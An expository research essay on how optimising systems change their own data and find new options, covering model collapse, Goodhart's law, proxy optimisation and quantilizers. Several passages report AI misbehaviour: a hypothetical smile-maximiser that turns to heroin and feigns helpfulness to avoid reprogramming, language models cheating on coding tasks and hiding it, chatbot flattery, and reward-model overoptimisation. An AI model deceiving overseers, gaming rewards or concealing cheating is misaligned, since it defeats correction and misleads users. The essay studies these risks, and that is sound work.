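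These results remove the older theory's most limiting restriction, but a stable mixture isn't necessarily a good one. The definition of stability compares models only on existing data, so it ignores the better data that an alternative model might have led to. For example, a bank whose high rates drive its customers into default may predict those defaults very well, so retraining gives it no reason to change.

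### Systems that act

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, so that it earns more reward over time. The usual theory assumes the environment's rules are fixed. In performative reinforcement learning, the policy can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads from one state to another.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two checks of whether a policy could do better. The local check weights each state by how often the current policy reaches it, while the global check uses how often the alternative policy would reach it. Mandal gives a method for producing a mixture of policies that passes the local check however the environment responds, even abruptly. No such general guarantee exists for the global check, because in one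 constructed case every mixture fails it by a definite margin, even though passing the local check is easy. If the policy can shift the transitions only within a limited range, a mixture can come close to passing the global check, but some gap remains, and it grows with that range.

A policy can look impossible to improve in the states it usually visits, even when a better policy would pass through states it rarely visits. Checking for improvements only in the usual states is less informative when the system could reach a wider range of states, which matters for systems whose options keep growing.

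Until recently, researchers in this field looked only for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to find the optimal policy, the one that receives the most reward in the environment it creates. That means rewarding a system for steering its environment. Whether this is desirable depends on how well the reward captures what people want from the changed environment, and the mathematics takes the reward as given.

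### One slip leads to another

A system can end up in unfamiliar states even if it isn't rewarded for influencing what it encounters. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert, such as a good driver, whose demonstrations show the road from the middle of the lane. If the learner drifts towards the edge, it sees a view that wasn't in the demonstrations, so it is likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything familiar.

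*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell about how fast an imitation learner's mistakes accumulate. If the learner errs with probability $e$ on states the expert visits, its total loss over a task of $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2e$. The square appears because an early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step, and a longer task has both more chances for that first mistake and more steps left after it.

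Suppose a learner makes an error once in 1,000 steps while on the expert's path, and every step after its first error is also wrong. Over 100 steps it will take about 4.9 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately after each error. Over 200 steps it will take about 19. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps, even though the error rate on the expert's path is the same.

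Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, lets the learner take part in producing its own training data. It works like this:

1. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task, and the researchers record the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the right action.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats.

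The bound then becomes roughly $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error on states the learner reaches and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length. If some mistakes can't be repaired even by the expert, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. DAgger did better than earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

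Language models have the same trouble when they work on their own output. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The summaries used as training inputs came from earlier models, so each newly trained model met unfamiliar inputs when it ran the whole procedure on its own summaries. The researchers trained the lowest level first and moved up once its summaries looked reasonable. They didn't measure how much the inputs changed, but they generally found that further training at the lowest level also improved the summaries one level up.

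Both remedies work because the learner can reach the unfamiliar states during training and someone knows what to do in them. An experienced driver, for example, can easily say how to steer back from the edge of the road. But an expert would be guessing when labeling a state that nobody has ever been in.

### With and without an incentive

A learner that drifts off the road changes its later inputs but gains nothing by it. In their work on auto-induced shift, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike examine when a system also acquires an incentive to change its inputs. In a medical example without that incentive, a model trained on hospital records rated asthma patients with pneumonia as low-risk because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relaxed their treatment because of that prediction, the patients would get sicker and the prediction would become false. The model would have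 changed its own data in a way that worsened its score.

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the learning method would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. For example, a news recommender would score better if hard-to-predict readers left. If its learning method doesn't account for how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's readership, the recommender won't learn to drive those readers away, so the incentive is hidden.

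The researchers built two small tests to see which methods keep such incentives hidden. The first is a prediction task with two random targets, and the right answer for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one target reduces accuracy now but makes the other target easier to predict on the next step. The second is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. The researchers set the learning method to count only the current reward, so they intended the agent to defect.

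Ordinary learning methods almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (using one learning process to tune another). It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Each learner still counted only its current reward. But learners that happened to cooperate had better scores when the best were copied, so cooperation spread. In both tests, large populations often failed to behave as intended.

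Selection over longer periods explains only part of this. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, also failed in three of five runs of the dilemma without meta-learning, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in those runs. An agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates just after cooperating, when rewards are high, and defects just after defecting, when they are low. Its estimate of each action's value therefore also includes the value of the situation in which it usually takes that action.

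To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, a method they call context swapping. A learner that made its environment more favourable therefore passed the benefit to the next learner. This brought the results of both tests close to normal, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

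It did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article raised a reader's interest in that topic, and readers stayed or left according to how much they liked what they saw. The researchers built the simulation so that every recommender changed its audience. Population-based training improved accuracy and also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

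These systems are tiny and their readers are invented, so the sizes of the effects mean little, but the mechanism is more general. A company that tries several versions of a product for a month and keeps the one with the best figures is also selecting over a longer period than any single prediction covers, and it might favour a version that has changed its users. Developers could build each version to ignore its future effects and still choose one that performs well because of them. The 60% threshold also gives some reason to doubt that tests on weak systems will reveal what stronger ones learn.

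### Training on machine-written text

Language models also change the data their successors learn from by adding text to the web. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output, and calls the result model collapse. In the early stage, the models lose information about rare cases. In the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

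Chance alone can remove rare patterns from the data. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 items, and a model produces 1,000 items for its successor to learn from, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, and the successor learns only from that sample, the phrase is permanently lost. If this process repeats for enough generations, only one kind of item will be left. Models also introduce errors because they can represent only a limited range of patterns and their training is imperfect.

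Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on text that earlier versions had generated from Wikipedia articles. Its predictions of real text got worse. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first version trained on generated text placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth wrote about translation into more than 100 languages. The decline was minor when the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each version's training.

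Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers keep their old data and add new machine-written text to it. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

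They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If each generation's data replace the last, the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, the error that round $i$ adds shrinks like $1/i^2$, so the total stays bounded, because the sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65. Data volume alone doesn't explain the difference, since the error still grew, though more slowly, when the researchers gave each model an equally large but wholly synthetic set.

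The evidence for accumulation has some gaps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so the experiment measured drift from a fixed starting set rather than from human writing. In a separate test with a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

Later work has mostly tried to establish when each result holds. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts at least eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under standard statistical assumptions. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. According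 to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone.

No single share of real data is safe for every model. Ten percent was nearly enough for OPT-125m but too little for the diffusion models in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), where errors kept building up and the output spread out over the generations instead of narrowing. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that developers keep, and how the training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when the training data is purely synthetic.

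Checking synthetic data can reduce model collapse. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites a proof that this works when the verification is good enough, and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) builds a training method around a strong labeller that answers machine-written questions. The checker adds information that the generating model lacked. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can verify a proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

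Model collapse can leave a system unprepared, even though it is mostly a loss of variety and so nearly the opposite of invention. Because of an earlier model's output, the new model's training data no longer includes some rare cases that still happen in the world.

### What the proofs take for granted

Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, puts outside change and learner-caused change on one scale. Let $T$ be the number of observations and $C_T$ the total distance the data distribution moves over that time, from both causes. The gap between a system's measured performance and its performance one step ahead is then of the order of

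$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{C_T}{T}.$$

Collecting more data shrinks the first term. The second term is the average movement per step, which stays the same size as long as the world keeps moving at the same pace. Zaichyk also proves that effects of that size on the next step can be statistically hard to detect from the performance record alone, so a long run of good results may not show that conditions are moving.

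This analysis requires the distributions to form a smooth family. The original theory of performative prediction also requires a smooth response, and it assumes that releasing the same model twice leads to the same data both times. An invention violates both conditions. A slight gain in a system's ability might be enough for it to find a new synthesis route, so a value of $\varepsilon$ estimated from earlier releases would be a poor guide. Withdrawing the system afterwards would not remove the discovery. Farina and Perdomo's guarantees still hold because they allow any response and any dependence on the past, so smoothness is no longer the main limit on the theory.

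Doing without a known space of outcomes is harder. Mandal's policies choose from a fixed, finite set of actions in a fixed, finite set of states. Farina and Perdomo need a loss that assigns a number to every possible case. In principle, a mathematician can make the space as large as necessary, for instance by including every possible text or sensor reading, but then the loss has to assign numbers to things nobody has thought of. A bank knows what a default costs it before it lends, but people have to find out what they can do with a new material before anyone can say which uses count as losses.

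The guarantees also concern averages. If losses run from 0 to 1, a single disaster in 10,000 rounds raises the average by at most 0.0001, so a mixture of models can be almost perfectly stable even if the disaster happens. That is tolerable for a news feed, where one bad recommendation does little harm, but it would be much less tolerable for a system that could do serious harm by finding a dangerous option once.

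## What fixed aims select when the options multiply

A system can start taking a dangerous option without any change in its aims. Its aims determine how it ranks courses of action, and it takes the highest-ranked one it can find and carry out. A new option can rank above all the existing ones, as ice cream did for people who already liked sweet and fatty food.

### The same aim with more to choose from

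Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, puts the argument in symbols. Let $V$ measure what people really value, with 0 standing for the outcome if nobody runs the AI at all. Let $U$ be the AI's own aim. At first the AI can choose only from a narrow set of policies, $\Pi_1$. Later it is cleverer or has more resources and can choose from a wider set, $\Pi_2$. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the policies in each set that the AI expects to produce the most $U$. The trouble arises when

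$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0,$$

where each expectation uses what the AI knows at the time. In words, the policy that best serves the AI's aim is good for people when the choice is narrow and bad for them when it is wide. $U$ is the same in both cases. If $U$ and $V$ ranked every policy alike, extra options could do no harm, because the old policy would still be available and the AI would drop it only for a better one.

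Arbital's example is an AI that tries to produce as many smiles as possible. The example is loosely based on an early published proposal to teach an AI its goal with pictures of smiling faces. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well, so it looks helpful to its programmers. Later it gains options that each produce more smiles than good work does: giving people heroin, stretching their mouths with steel fingers, and filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

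Correcting the AI along the way may not help much. In one version of the story, the AI discovers tickling, and the programmers change its aim to exclude smiles produced that way. The rest of the aim stays the same, so when heroin becomes available, the AI ranks it highly for much the same reason.

This can happen without deception. During testing, the smile-maximiser may never have thought of heroin, and both it and its programmers may correctly expect its current policy to turn out well. Arbital treats deception as a separate case, where the programmers expect a good outcome but the AI already expects one they would consider bad. An AI that understood its programmers might refuse to hand out heroin today because it expected them to reprogram it otherwise.

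The philosopher John Danaher has objected to predictions of AI catastrophe on the grounds that developers could test a system in a constrained environment before releasing it. An honest smile-maximiser would fail such a test as soon as it had the option of giving people heroin, but a deceptive one might pass.

The inequality also assumes that the AI has one consistent aim and picks whatever serves it best. Many real systems fit that description only loosely, and a system whose aim ruled out some actions, instead of scoring them all, would behave differently. The experiment in which harmless new skills made five models act unsafely more often doesn't show whether a fixed aim was the cause.

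### Picking the best of many

A wider choice can do harm, then, but how often it does depends on how $U$ differs from $V$. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, begin with the simplest case. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. In the simplest version the proxy is the true value plus an unrelated, normally distributed error:

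$$U = V + \text{error}.$$

Suppose value and error are both standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An option picked at random is then worth 0 on average. The best guess at any option's true value is half its score, because value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores.

If the system takes the highest-scoring of 10 options, that option's score averages 2.18 and its true value averages 1.09. With 1,000 options, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. In both cases error makes up half of the average score, so anyone who trusts the score will be disappointed on average. But the option chosen from the larger set is still worth about twice as much.

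*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because a system can use Bayes' rule to correct for the error. In this example, the correction halves all the scores without changing their order, so the system picks the same option as before but has a lower estimate of that option's value.

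### Large errors and broken links

The result depends heavily on how errors are distributed. Suppose that one option in 1,000 also has a fault that adds between 50 and 1,000 points to its score, unrelated to its value. A set of 10 options will probably contain no faults. A set of 10,000 will almost certainly contain several, and the system will choose the option with the largest fault, which is worth no more on average than one picked at random. If the faulty options also tend to be bad, with an average value of −5, the system's choice will be worse on average than a random one.

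| Number of options | Value of the top scorer, normal error only | With rare faults unrelated to value | With rare faults on options worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −2.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 | −5.00 |

The faults are equally common in every row. A system that searched only 10 options would look almost the same in all three columns, so a developer who tested it at that scale would have little warning of the results in the last row.

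El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for smoother distributions. They find that how well the proxy correlates with true value among the top scorers depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, this correlation fades to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. When errors follow a power law, very large ones are uncommon but not negligible. In that case, if true value lies between 0 and 1, stricter selection first raises the expected value of the chosen options, then lowers it, eventually to what choosing at random would give.

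If a proxy's correlation with true value is 0.99 over all the options, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule for normal errors implies that selection remains reliable down to roughly the best one in 50 billion. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest taking at least the top 14%. Under that rule, the correlation would have to be 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely.

Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and value can even become negative. An option with little value needs a large error to reach a high score, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the passing score is 2 and the power law's exponent is 3.5. Worthless options that pass then score 3.33 on average, while passing options with the highest possible value, 1, average only 2.67.

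True value can instead have a thicker tail than the error in the score. Then the correlation between score and true value among top scorers approaches 1, and choosing the option with the highest score is an excellent policy. This might be true of inventions, since a few are worth far more than the rest. Nobody knows which tail will be thicker for the options that a capable AI discovers.

Most of these results assume that error is independent of value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give one example in which error depends on value. The error averages zero at every level of value, but its tail is thickest where value is lowest. As selection gets stricter in this example, the expected value of the chosen options falls without limit.

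There is reason to expect error and value to be connected among unfamiliar options. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Someone who learned how its readings relate to damage on ordinary days would get that relationship wrong in a severe storm. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than ordinary error because the system's behaviour changes sharply when it becomes more powerful.

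In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, someone uses wind speed measurements to decide where to build windmills. The measurements are correct, but if enough windmills go up in one area, they slow the wind, and the measurements no longer predict the wind there. This is a small-scale case of self-induced novelty, because the builder's own actions made accurate data unreliable.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar loop with a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The designers' test used the user's correct original taste but set its resistance to this drift at ten times the true value. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the algorithm with the best test score, 61,099, gave a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang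 don't treat such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test can correlate well with true satisfaction across all the candidates and still fail for the top-scoring one, which a developer would release.

Real language models show some of the same effects. Developers often train them to earn a high score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that as training keeps raising the score from such a proxy, true quality can rise for a while and then fall. As a possible partial explanation, they suggest that if informative answers are usually longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training on its scores will then produce long answers that are no more informative.

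They also warned that their curves might fail once models could manipulate the proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. That warning now looks timely, because research from 2025, cited in the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, found that language models cheated on coding and problem-solving tasks and concealed it. Neth also attributes some flattery and deception by chatbots to training on human feedback, since users reward answers they like.

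Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) report a more encouraging measurement in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers commonly penalise a model during training for straying too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors have light tails, loosening this penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily valuable. If the tails are heavy, some policies can get unlimited reward despite the penalty while being no more valuable than the original model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. This is good news for scoring text with those models, but it may not carry over to actions in the world, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could well have heavy tails.

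### What the aim leaves out

An aim can omit something people value even when there is no measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when the omitted things compete for resources with the things the aim includes. In one example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They can't easily measure the last two, so they tell the system to increase the first two. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

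Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, which it measures. When all four quantities reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still increase, so the system keeps shifting resources. If no quantity can fall below 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.07 each and the other two at 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

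Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem generalises this under five assumptions:

1. People value several features of the world, and their utility is continuous and increases with each feature.
2. The AI's proxy covers only some of these features and is continuous and increasing in each one it covers.
3. The features share limited resources, so only some combinations are possible, and each feature has a lowest possible value.
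4. The AI keeps improving the proxy until it is as high as the resources allow, or without limit if they set none.
5. Going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level of utility one cares to name. (Formally, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach a given level of utility form a compact set.)

If the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. The main theorem is that utility eventually falls below any chosen level if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. This is true for every proxy that leaves something out and every method of optimising it.

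The condition about how far a feature can fall matters because it can determine whether maximising a proxy does harm. In Neth's example, there are two features, happiness and beauty, and the AI maximises only happiness. If both start at 2, happiness ends at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, so the total rises slightly. If both start at 3, the same process lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. Neth also objects that the fifth assumption excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

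Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems a better guide to when people should worry, because it concerns particular things that an aim omits. Many people would accept that it holds for clean air or personal freedom, but perhaps not for the diversity of a news feed.

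New options could help or hurt in this model. If discoveries raised the recommender's limit from 100 to 10,000, diversity and well-being would still end at 0, but revenue and engagement would reach about 71 each, and the total would be far higher than before. Judging the result by a simple sum assumes that people accept this trade, and they would have to decide whether they really do. New options could also push well-being well below 0, because a system that could once only make a community duller might become able to turn its members against each other.

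The theorem describes the end of a process but not how long the process takes. The paper's meta-review for the 2020 NeurIPS conference included a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes help. If the AI somehow holds every omitted feature constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the AI doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. Neth points out that to choose each new proxy, people must measure the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. A less demanding rule is to stop whenever life seems to be getting worse, but the damage may appear late or have some other cause.

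### Choosing from a trusted range

Another remedy is to select less aggressively. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a system called a quantilizer. Developers first specify a trusted range of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. The system ranks these by how well they serve its aim and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so with $q = 0.1$ it picks from the best tenth. A plan to reduce cancer by increasing some other fatal disease might score well, but people would hardly ever choose it, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it either.

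Taylor's guarantee follows from simple counting. Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes each remaining action ten times as likely as it was in the trusted range, and no action becomes more likely than that. So if every action has some hidden cost of zero or more,

$$\text{expected cost of the quantilizer} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected cost of the trusted range}.$$

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on cost does better by the system's own aim.

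The faulty options in the earlier table show how useful this can be. Suppose the trusted range is that whole population of options, where one in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful choice counts as 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is then 0.001 for the trusted range and at most 0.01 for a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. The quantilizer reaches that limit because every faulty option scores in the top tenth. Even so, if faulty options are worth −5, its choices are worth 1.18 on average however many options there are, while a system that takes the top scorer out of 10,000 gets −5.

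The weakness is that the trusted range can become more harmful. Suppose it consists of the sell orders that human traders normally place, which are mostly harmless when one trader places them. If thousands of copies of a system placed the same orders at once, they might crash the market. If the share of harmful orders in the range rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the bound for $q = 0.1$ becomes 0.5, so up to half of the quantilizer's choices could be harmful. In the example with faulty options, a rise to one harmful option in 20 would lower the average value of the quantilizer's choices from 1.18 to −1.78.

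Developers couldn't fix this by choosing a larger $q$. Even the largest possible value, 1, which means copying the trusted range, now results in a loss of 0.05. They would have to find out that the old actions had become dangerous and then choose a new range.

Ordinary quantilizers also have trouble with long tasks, and MIRI acknowledges that they behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions become 10 billion times as likely as in the trusted range. The guarantee is then nearly worthless against a harm that depends on the whole sequence, such as slowly gaining control of a market. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently, but it assumes that harms are independent.

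Quantilizing can still be worthwhile when the score is unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) examines agents that sometimes observe a false reward, and finds that choosing randomly among high-scoring states limits the damage. A quantilizing agent may give up much of the observed reward, but it often earns more true reward than an agent that maximizes observed reward.

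A trusted range drawn from past human behaviour also leaves out actions that nobody had thought of, so a quantilizer will not select a newly discovered option, whether it is a cure or a disaster. Developers who want the benefit of a discovery have to add it to the range, and the guarantee is then useful only if they have a good idea of how much harm it might do.

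## How AI discoveries create new options

The physics that makes a freezer work was the same 100,000 years ago, but nobody could build one until people had made a long series of discoveries. Many options depend on knowledge in this way, so a system that can add to its knowledge can also add to its options.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes divides discovery into three parts in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. People generate ideas, select the better ones, and build further ideas on those, with no fixed end. Natural selection does the same with genetic variants. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them any new data.

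The loop has to generate ideas, select among them, and accumulate the ones it selects. Without selection, the system fills up with nonsense, and it has to start again each time if it doesn't accumulate what it selects.

Selection can rely on outside evidence. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had the rules built in, so it could always determine who had won. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean provide similar evidence by checking every step of a proof. Selection can also rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Mathematicians built their subject without proof assistants, so they must have had considerable discernment, and it improved with practice even though nobody supplied the right answers. Discernment matters most in fields such as law, military strategy and business,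 where no program can check an answer. Byrnes considers the cynical objection that these are exactly the fields that make no progress, which he thinks has some truth but is far too strong.

He expects the loop to carry a system beyond its training because the same method works on any orderly subject. People who had learned to test theories in physics could test them in biology too. Each finding makes others possible, and many findings change what the system can do. Experiments don't correct aims the way they correct theories. Engineers with a false theory of refrigeration find out when their freezer stays warm, but if they fill a working freezer with ice cream, no experiment will show them that this was a bad use for it.

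### Pope's case against a second leap

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human leap had a cause that AI development doesn't share. As Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, almost everything an animal learned used to die with it, and only genes carried information to the next generation. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a 20-year generation that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned reached their successors, culture would still advance about

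$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^9}{10^4} = 120{,}000$$

times as fast as genes. Once people could pass on what they knew, they began to use an enormous capacity for learning that evolution had been throwing away.

AI developers throw away far less computation because they put most of it into one large training run instead of millions of small ones, and each leading model uses several times as much as the one before. Even if they could reuse all the computation behind earlier models, they would gain little compared with what humans gained from culture.

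Pope also objects to the comparison between ancient and modern humans. A person born today grew up in a world with freezers and their brain learned from it, unlike an ancient human who had just moved there. In machine-learning terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs of the same design on different data. This is a good objection to comparing humans with a model that has stopped learning. It is weaker against the story of Ev, because Byrnes compares humans with AI systems that keep learning after their designer leaves.

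Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, disputed the idea that the human case is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule shows where the two disagree. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to make sudden leaps, and $J$ the fact that humans made one. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid J)}{P(\text{not } G \mid J)} = \frac{P(J \mid G)}{P(J \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}.$$

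Pope holds that culture would have caused the human leap whether or not $G$ is true. Both probabilities in the middle fraction are then about 1, so the leap doesn't change the odds. Mowshowitz replies that if civilisation had instead taken millions of years of steady progress, everyone would have counted that as evidence about AI, so the actual leap must count as well. This follows only if steady progress was a real possibility. If the chance of a leap was one half without $G$ and about 1 with it, seeing the leap doubles the odds of $G$. Pope and Mowshowitz therefore disagree about how completely culture explains the leap. One reader of Pope's essay doubted that culture explains everything, since abilities jumped again after enough modern humans had come together.

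Pope still thinks AI could progress very fast, either by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He considers the second route riskier, since training on self-chosen data could gradually pull a system away from human values. He also expects a system would struggle to master a new field without gathering data from it. Mowshowitz sees little difference between these routes and what human culture did.

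Byrnes answers that transmission belongs only to the first part of the loop. Language models already take in and pass on ideas about as readily as people do, and they would change much more if they could also judge ideas and keep building on the good ones. He also does not accept that new data is the main limit. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and many answers may already be in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

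Pope's best points are about speed. A slow loop would give developers more time to notice each new option and respond to it, but the original training still wouldn't have covered those options.

### A game of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) shows the loop on a small scale. Two teams of one to three agents each played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, two ramps, and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders scored 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents got no points for touching a box or a ramp.

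| New strategy | Approximate games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them to the forts | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | More than 380 million |

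According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and fort building, and they expected no further strategies once the ramps were locked. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the arena, which the team called box surfing. They could do this because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. In *Emergent tool use*, the team admits that it hadn't known its environment supported some of these strategies.

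Some hiders also surprised Baker and colleagues by running out of the play area, using boxes as shields. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in.

The scoring and physics stayed the same throughout training. Box surfing was possible from the first game, but no agent could do it until the seekers had learned to use ramps and the hiders had locked the ramps away. Agents produced new behaviour by varying their play, and training kept what scored well.

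The researchers found that more varied training led to more inventions. When they removed the randomly placed walls, the agents got through at most four of the six stages. A little variety in training made the CoinRun agents behave more as their designers intended, but here it helped agents find strategies their designers hadn't thought of. Developers who widen the training distribution may get both effects.

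The experiment is far from open-ended discovery. The agents needed hundreds of millions of games, and the researchers doubt that this environment would produce a seventh strategy. The skills also transferred poorly. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than the alternatives on only three of five other tasks with the same kinds of objects.

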